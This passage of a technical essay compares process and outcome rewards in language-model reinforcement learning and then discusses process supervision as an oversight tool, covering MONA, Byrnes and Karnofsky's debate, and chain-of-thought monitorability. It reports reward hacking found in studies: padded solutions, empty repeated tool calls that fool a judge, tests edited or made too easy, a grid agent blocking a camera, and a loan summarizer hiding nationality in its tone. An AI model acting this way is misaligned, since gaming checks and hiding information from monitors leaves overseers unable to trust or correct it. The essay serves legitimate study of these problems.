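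Under this rule, the gate keeps a wrong answer from earning more than a correct one, but it doesn't correct a step score that is biased toward one method, so one correct answer can earn much less than another. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, a correct answer that follows the reference and a correct answer that uses a different method. Their rewards are 0.10, 0.10, 1.21 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.44. The second correct answer falls below the mean and gets an advantage of −0.20, so training discourages a valid solution. If the two wrong answers were instead correct and followed the reference, the advantage of the answer using a different method would be −1.73.

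Gating also removes the step scores when they would help the policy most. If every rollout fails, all the step scores are multiplied by zero, and only formatting can distinguish the rollouts. Gating may not prevent reward hacking either. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) gives bonuses for optional tools only to successful rollouts, as one part of a detailed reward, but reports that policies still learned to exploit its dense rewards.

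### Ranking only the failures

The opposite choice is to treat all successes alike and use the process score to tell failures apart. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) does this in the tool-use training for Agents-A1, an agent with 35 billion parameters. A language model checks each rollout against a list of requirements, and the process score is the share that the rollout meets. The advantage is

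A = outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage (failed rollouts only)

The process advantage compares a failure only with the other failures in its group. Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds, and the other three meet 80%, 50% and 20% of the requirements. The outcome advantages are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The process term adds +0.61, 0 and −0.61 to the failures, for totals of about +0.03, −0.58 and −1.19. Training therefore barely changes the probability of the 80% attempt and discourages the 20% attempt most. If all four rollouts fail, their outcome advantages are zero, so the update comes entirely from the process term.

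The paper leaves successes out because they already meet every requirement, and scoring them again would count the same thing twice. This also helps when a task has many solutions, because a success by an unusual route gets full credit even if the list of requirements describes the usual one. But failed attempts at the unusual route can still rank low, which may make that route harder to discover.

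The published results don't isolate the effect of this rule. The tool-use version of the model improved from 26.0% to 44.2% on VitaBench, a test of everyday service tasks, but that gain comes from both imitation training and reinforcement learning on 64 hard tasks. On τ²-bench, the score rose from 32.5% to 82.5%, but the lower figure is the team's own measurement of the starting model, whose official score is 81.2%.

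Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also rank failures against each other, but they let correct rollouts keep their process scores. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest possible value of a fraction with four variables. The policy treated all four as equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument was orderly, and a process reward model gave it 0.736. The group's wrong answers scored 0.643 on average, so this one received a bonus of 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093.

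Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting this average reduces noise in the update without changing its expected value. That would be true of an average over all rollouts, but this one covers only the failures, so subtracting it does change the expected update. A better argument for the method is that giving every failure the same positive bonus pushes the policy toward failing, and the subtraction removes that push.

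One scheme that combines process and outcome rewards always gives correct solutions a positive bonus, so a grader that gives an unusual method a low score can shrink the bonus but can't turn it into a penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with eight rollouts per problem scored 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for an outcome-only version trained with sixteen.

### Using step scores to choose the training data

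Another option is to keep the process score out of the reward and use it to decide which rollouts the policy learns from. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, call their version PROF, for process consistency filter. It works like this:

1. The policy produces more rollouts than training needs, for example 16 when the update will use 8.
2. A checker marks the answers, and a process reward model scores the steps.
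3. PROF separates correct from incorrect rollouts and decides how many of each to keep, as close to half and half as possible.
4. It keeps the correct rollouts with the highest average step scores. One version discards incorrect rollouts at random, and another aims to discard those with sound-looking steps.
5. GRPO trains on what is left, using only the outcome reward.

If 12 of the 16 rollouts are correct, PROF keeps the best 4 of those and all 4 incorrect ones. It ranks the two groups separately because incorrect rollouts often contain several correct steps, and ranking all the rollouts together removed too many incorrect ones.

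Ye and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO and with a blend that adds the average step score to the outcome reward. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Blend | PROF, failures at random | PROF, both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

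The blend did worse than using no step scores. Its outputs became longer and less varied, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the policy was padding its solutions with repetitive steps to raise the average score. The weights did meet the earlier condition that no failure can outscore a success, since outcomes counted as 1 or −1 and the step score had a weight of 0.8, with step scores between 0 and 1. But the policy could still gain by padding, because a padded correct solution scored higher than a plain one.

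To show why filtering is needed, Ye and colleagues had Claude examine 2,000 samples from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. PROF removed 65.88% of these flawed responses by discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter helps but is far from precise. By these figures, about 18% of the correct responses it kept were still flawed.

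Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test answers from the trained GRPO model and 6% of those from the trained PROF model. The 26% came from different questions, so it isn't an exact baseline, but ordinary outcome training apparently produced most of the improvement. PROF also needs more computation per update because it discards half of what it generates, although it kept its lead when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same total computation.

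A filter harms valid but unusual solutions less than a biased reward does. The filter drops a correct rollout with a low step score from the batch, so the rollout gets no update, whereas the gated reward could give it a negative one. Such solutions can still become less likely as training reinforces the familiar ones that remain. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove diverse but valid solutions if the grader is biased against them.

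### Changing the mixture during training

Process rewards help most when successes are rare, so a designer might start with them and move to outcome rewards as the policy improves. Ma and colleagues did something similar for research agents, scoring answers mainly on their supporting evidence at first and on correctness later. The general reason for such a schedule, according to *RSPO* (2026), is that dense process rewards speed up training but can be inconsistent with the outcome.

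Ending training with a pure outcome reward ensures that the final stage no longer rewards failed attempts whose steps look good, but it doesn't undo the effects of the earlier stage. Suppose the process reward favors steps that match a reference solution and, by the time of the switch, has cut the probability of another valid route to 0.1%. A group of eight rollouts then contains that route less than 1% of the time, so the outcome reward can rarely reinforce it. Switching earlier reduces this risk but gives up some of the process reward's help with hard tasks.

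Controlled comparisons of fixed reward mixtures with schedules that change the mixture over time are hard to find. Such schedules also treat all tasks alike, although a policy may have mastered one task and never solved another. The alternative is to set the mixture for each task according to the policy's success rate on it.

### Lean4AgenticRL

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) combines a switch of this kind with scores at three levels. It trains agents to repair software and perform command-line tasks. The agent explores the problem, writes a plan and then carries it out. Other language models translate the plan into Lean, with conditions that each stage must satisfy, and assign the agent's actions to the stages.

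The three scores are

- an outcome score of 1 or −1 for the whole rollout, from the task's tests;
- a stage score of 1 or −1, depending on whether the stage met its conditions;
- a tool-call score of 0 or −1, where −1 marks an empty action.

The stage score has a weight of 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one. A step in a successful rollout therefore earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 if its stage met its conditions and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it didn't. In a failed rollout, the values are −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. An empty action lowers the step's reward to −1, unless it is already lower:

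| | Stage met | Stage missed | Empty action, stage met | Empty action, stage missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollout | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Failed rollout | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

Ordinary steps in a successful attempt always earn more than steps in a failed one. The tool-call score can only lower the reward, so the policy can't earn reward by making extra calls.

The stage and tool-call scores apply only if none of the rollouts in a group succeed or at least 75% do, because an outcome reward gives the weakest or least stable signal in those groups. With the 32 rollouts per task that Wang and colleagues used, that means either no successes or at least 24. In all other groups, every step of the execution phase gets only the outcome score.

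The method computes advantages by comparing steps in the same general stage across rollouts, so it doesn't compare writing a test with reading a file. Suppose every rollout fails, there are no empty actions, and half of the steps in a stage belong to rollouts that met its conditions. Those steps get a reward of −0.8 and the others get −1.2, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The weight of 0.2 doesn't affect the size of the advantages, for the reason given earlier. The stage scores therefore affect the policy at full strength when every rollout fails, so their accuracy matters a great deal.

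Training improved both of the main models. (Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 command-line tasks.)

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 44.0% → 64.2% | 19.3% → 32.8% | 16.1% → 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 83.0% → 84.2% | 64.7% → 68.2% | 69.6% → 77.3% |

These gains include the effect of the outcome reward. A fairer test is a shorter run in which Wang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model with and without the process scores. On software repair, the outcome-only version improved for 15 steps but fell back to about its starting level by step 20. The version trained with both rewards improved for all 30 steps and reached 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

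The same short run without the penalty for empty actions reached only 49.4%. The model repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training, and it made 18.7% more tool calls than the fully trained version. Many of the extra actions were empty, such as printing a fixed message or reading the same file again. They earned rewards because a language model judges the stage conditions that code can't check. For example, if a condition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times.

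With the penalty in place, such behavior almost disappeared. The penalty follows six fixed rules against actions such as running the same command a third time in a row, running a command that only waits, or writing a script that only prints constants. A model can't easily persuade fixed rules to make an exception, but they catch only the useless actions that someone anticipated. They may also penalize some sensible actions, such as pausing while a server starts.

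Lean guarantees only that verdicts on the individual conditions are combined by strict logic. Language models write the formal version of the plan, divide the rollout into stages and supply some of the verdicts. Wang and colleagues used Claude to check 5,912 stage scores and found 4.84% of them wrong. That average is low, but training can push a policy toward the cases that the judge gets wrong, as happened in the run without the penalty.

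The method suits tasks with many valid solutions better than a reference call chain does, because the agent follows its own plan. This creates a different incentive, to write plans with easy stages. Wang and colleagues reduce it by basing the reward for the planning phase only on the final outcome. They didn't test the stage scores or the 75% rule separately, so it's unknown how much each contributes.

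In one task chosen as an illustration, the 27-billion-parameter model failed at its first three checkpoints and succeeded at the fourth. The three failures received the same outcome score, but the share of stages met rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6, and reached 5 of 5 at the fourth checkpoint. Some of the rise in the share came from shorter plans, but the number of stages met also grew before the first success.

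## Process supervision as a way to oversee AI systems

Some researchers want to reward the steps an AI system takes mainly to improve oversight, rather than to raise test scores. If people can judge those steps, they may be able to oversee the system on tasks where results are hard to measure or easy to fake.

### The argument from Ought

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for the research organization Ought. They point out that people often trust a piece of work because they understand how it was done, without having seen similar work succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well.

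The same kind of trust would be useful for tasks whose results arrive late or never. For example, a model that forecasts a vaccine's effects over thirty years could not be rewarded for accuracy until those years had passed, which is too late for training. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose breaking such tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and grade each part. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard the badly designed ones and summarize the rest. A person can check each of these steps without knowing whether iron supplements work.

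Their other argument is about safety. A measured outcome is usually a stand-in for what people want, and it may be easier for a capable system to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Training without an outcome measure leaves the system none to game. It can still game the grades for its steps, as policies did when they earned rewards for tool calls whose results they ignored.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect constant pressure to abandon the approach. For example, a question-answering system might have separate parts for writing search queries, extracting passages and summarizing them, each trained on human feedback. Its developers could probably improve the answers by retraining the query writer on ratings of the final answer, but then nobody could say what makes a good query except that it raises the rating. DeepSeek's decision to drop step graders and train R1-Zero on checks of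 its final answers fits this prediction.

The essay suggests that an advanced process-based system might reject changes that blur the roles of its parts, even under pressure to improve results. But its owners would have to want that rule, and they are the ones under that pressure. Separate parts may survive simply because they are easy to reuse. For instance, one vision network can serve many kinds of robot.

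### OpenAI's claim about reasoning

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), published alongside *Let's Verify Step by Step*, claims that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse, but outcome supervision may reward reasoning that nobody would endorse. OpenAI also argues that process supervision has a negative "alignment tax" in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance lost by making a system safer, so a negative one means that the safer method also performs better.

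The experiments support only part of this. They showed that step labels produce a better grader for choosing among finished solutions, but they did not establish that a policy trained on that grader's scores would reason in ways people endorse, or that such training would not reduce performance. OpenAI says it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

### Step rewards that still depend on outcomes

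Many step rewards don't have the safety benefit that Ought describes. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward when its program passes the tests, and one of its steps is to edit the tests so that they can't fail. A label based on sampled continuations, like those in *Math-Shepherd*, gives this step the highest score because every continuation passes. A person who reviewed the edit beforehand would reject it. The label applies to a single step, but it is calculated from outcomes, so any fault in the outcome measure carries over into it.

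Outcome pressure can also enter through the training algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO for step grades that credits each step with the grades of all later steps. The policy can therefore learn to take early steps whose only merit is making later high grades easier to get, even if a careful person supplies every grade.

To avoid both problems, the overseer must grade each step on its expected value, without seeing what it leads to, and the training method must not pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

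### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", combines these two conditions. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a in state sᵢ that maximizes

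r(sᵢ, a) + expected value of (γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + …)

where r is the reward for a step and γ discounts later rewards. MONA removes everything after the first term and adds the overseer's approval:

r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimization is short-sighted because a step gets no credit for what happens afterwards. The policy can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer can recognize as useful. Approval can come from a person, a trained model or even a research project, as long as it doesn't depend on observing what the action led to.

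Approval in MONA resembles the potential in potential-based shaping, but shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, even if that policy exploits a faulty reward. MONA drops later rewards to change which policy is best.

### Tests that are too easy

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In one problem, the program must determine whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles would be correct, and a program that always answers "True" would pass every one.

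The grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the grade for the program. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get full marks, worth 0.1, and the program then scores 0.95 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the easy tests a reward of 1.05 and the thorough ones 0.7. MONA gives both 0.1, so training does not favor easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using identical grading. The ordinary models learned to write easy tests and simplistic programs. They earned more reward than the MONA models, but their programs did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

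The grader did not score test coverage, so the reward did not favor thorough tests. The MONA models presumably wrote reasonable tests because they already tended to, and a model without that tendency might not have. The setup was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its work.

### Blocking the camera

The other main experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The intended solution is to push in one box, which the camera then detects, ending the episode. But an agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes. If the intended solution takes 10 moves and the one that blocks the camera takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 for the first and 1.70 for the second.

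Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval was ideal because the researchers computed it from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, an agent trained to maximize only its immediate reward often failed at the task. Optimizing over a few future steps restored good performance, but optimizing over too many brought back the hack.

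Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned overseer that predicts how likely an action is to be part of intended behavior or of hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Since the agent mostly failed at the task, the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The runs were short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low success rate doesn't show that learned approval can't work.

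### Approval that depends on results

A third experiment shows why approval has to ignore outcomes. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary alone to accept or reject the application. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than was possible without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as high as was possible without using it.

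Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of a model read each summary and make the decision, and based the approval instead on whether that decision was right. The policy learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, even though the optimization was still short-sighted. Step labels from sampled continuations also depend on later results, so using them as approval would probably allow the same kind of hacking.

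### When the overseer can't recognize a good step

The most serious objection for tasks with many valid solutions is that overseers may not recognize a good step on a route they don't know. For example, 8÷(3−8÷3) solves the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, but an overseer who thinks fractions won't help will disapprove of starting with 8÷3. An outcome reward would reinforce that step if the policy tried it and succeeded, but under MONA the later success never counts in the step's favor, so the overseer's mistake persists.

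Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant, and the researchers say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, argues that process-based supervision would hurt even ordinary projects. The version he analyzes comes from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and Byrnes now identifies it with MONA. Suppose an AI system designing an airplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This might be exactly what the project needs, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Because the system is trying only to get a high grade, the overseer has to be able to pick the useful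 question out of thousands that look just as reasonable.

Requests for information are especially hard to grade. In another of Byrnes's examples, the system says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the system really doesn't know the rule, and the overseer can't see whether it does. Byrnes concludes that the alignment tax for very capable systems would be high and possibly "infinite", meaning that they couldn't do anything significant. He bases this on a particular view of how future AI will learn and warns that it may not apply to language models.

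One reply is that overseers can read a project's history and grade the next step knowing how the last one turned out. If an overseer approves a click on the wrong link, they can then approve going back, so the agent may be slow but not useless. This reply works better for booking a table than for designing an airplane, where a mistake may not show up for months.

The policy can also explain an unfamiliar step before the overseer grades it. An overseer who doubts the step 8÷3 only has to read the next two, 3−8÷3 = ⅓ and 8÷⅓ = 24, to see why it helps. For larger decisions, Farquhar and colleagues suggest consulting a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But a policy that explains its steps can learn to persuade the overseer instead of being right, and traders might correctly predict that a loan summary with a hidden signal will earn a high reward but not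 tell the overseer why.

### Does approval cap performance?

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy trained on approval can do better than its overseer. If the approval for each possible step accurately reflects how well an expert would do after it, and training works perfectly, the policy does at least as well as the expert.

The puzzle with 2, 3, 4 and 6 shows how a policy that follows an expert's approval can do better than the expert. Suppose the expert solves the puzzle half the time, and the approval for a step equals the expert's chance of solving it after that step. From any position where the expert has a chance, at least one next step keeps that chance at least as high. A policy that always takes the step with the highest approval therefore never reaches a position where the expert has no chance, and solves the puzzle every time.

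Process supervision works because choosing the best of several steps is easier than finding the whole solution. But if the expert would never finish the problem after a step that uses fractions, an accurate approval score for that step is zero, and the policy won't learn to take it. A policy can apply its overseer's judgment more consistently than the overseer does, but it can't learn the value of a solution path the overseer doesn't see.

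Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking. MONA is most useful when people trust neither the outcome measure nor their ability to detect its failures. It adds little for a task with a sound checker, such as the 24 puzzle.

### Approved steps that make a bad plan

A sequence of acceptable steps can still lead to a bad outcome. In the 24 puzzle, every step of the route that ends at 15 instead of 24 is correct arithmetic, so only an overseer who thinks ahead would reject it.

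Harmful plans may be harder to spot. MONA removes the incentive to set up a later hack, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that it doesn't rule hacks out. A policy could take a step that looks useful for other reasons and happens to make a hack possible. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks. They also advise making steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, though this may be difficult for very capable systems.

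MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, a policy could pass its own tests by storing the expected answers in its program. More generally, training on approval rewards any policy for making its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expects explanations to become gradually more manipulative where overseers can't check them. Karnofsky replies that overselling a proposal is not the kind of behavior that leads to an AI system escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively accepts this.

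Karnofsky and Byrnes disagree more about goals that a system acquires without being directly rewarded for them. Karnofsky thinks such goals are less likely to arise when training never rewards the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Byrnes considers them a major problem that process supervision doesn't solve, because the system may spend hours planning unobserved before each approved step.

### Are outcome-trained systems easier to predict?

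Another objection to Ought's argument is that a complicated process may be harder to understand than a simple goal. If a system has learned to win at chess, an observer who doesn't understand its moves can still predict that it will probably win. A program with thousands of lines of human-written code can fail in ways its programmers did not foresee. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better instead of supervising the steps.

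This argument works well for chess, where the rules define winning exactly. It is weaker when the measure is faulty, since knowing that an agent learned to pass tests isn't enough to predict whether it will fix the program or exploit the tests. Many policies can earn the same reward in training and behave differently in new situations. The more valid routes a task has, the harder it is to predict from the goal which one the system will take, and some routes may have side effects that the outcome measure doesn't capture.

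### When the reward depends on visible reasoning

Grading a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less useful for oversight. The reasoning sometimes reveals that a model intends to cheat, and developers use automated monitors to look for such signs. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write such reasoning and still cheat.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and public bodies, warns that directly supervising a model's reasoning may make that reasoning reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Korbak and colleagues still think a developer might reasonably use process supervision if it greatly improved a model's behavior and made monitoring only slightly less effective. The views in the paper are the researchers' own, but one of them,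 Bowen Baker of OpenAI, also contributed to OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which presented the supervision of reasoning as a safety benefit.

Monitoring is also getting harder for other reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its visible reasoning.

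One possible compromise is to grade only the step a model proposes and leave the reasoning before it ungraded, so that a monitor can still read that reasoning. Karnofsky's version of process supervision allows this because the overseer judges only the proposals. But Korbak and colleagues note that pressure on a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning, since the same weights produce both.

A mistake in the loan experiment shows that a model may hide information even when training does not reward hiding it. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it for doing so. The model still left nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it through their tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training.
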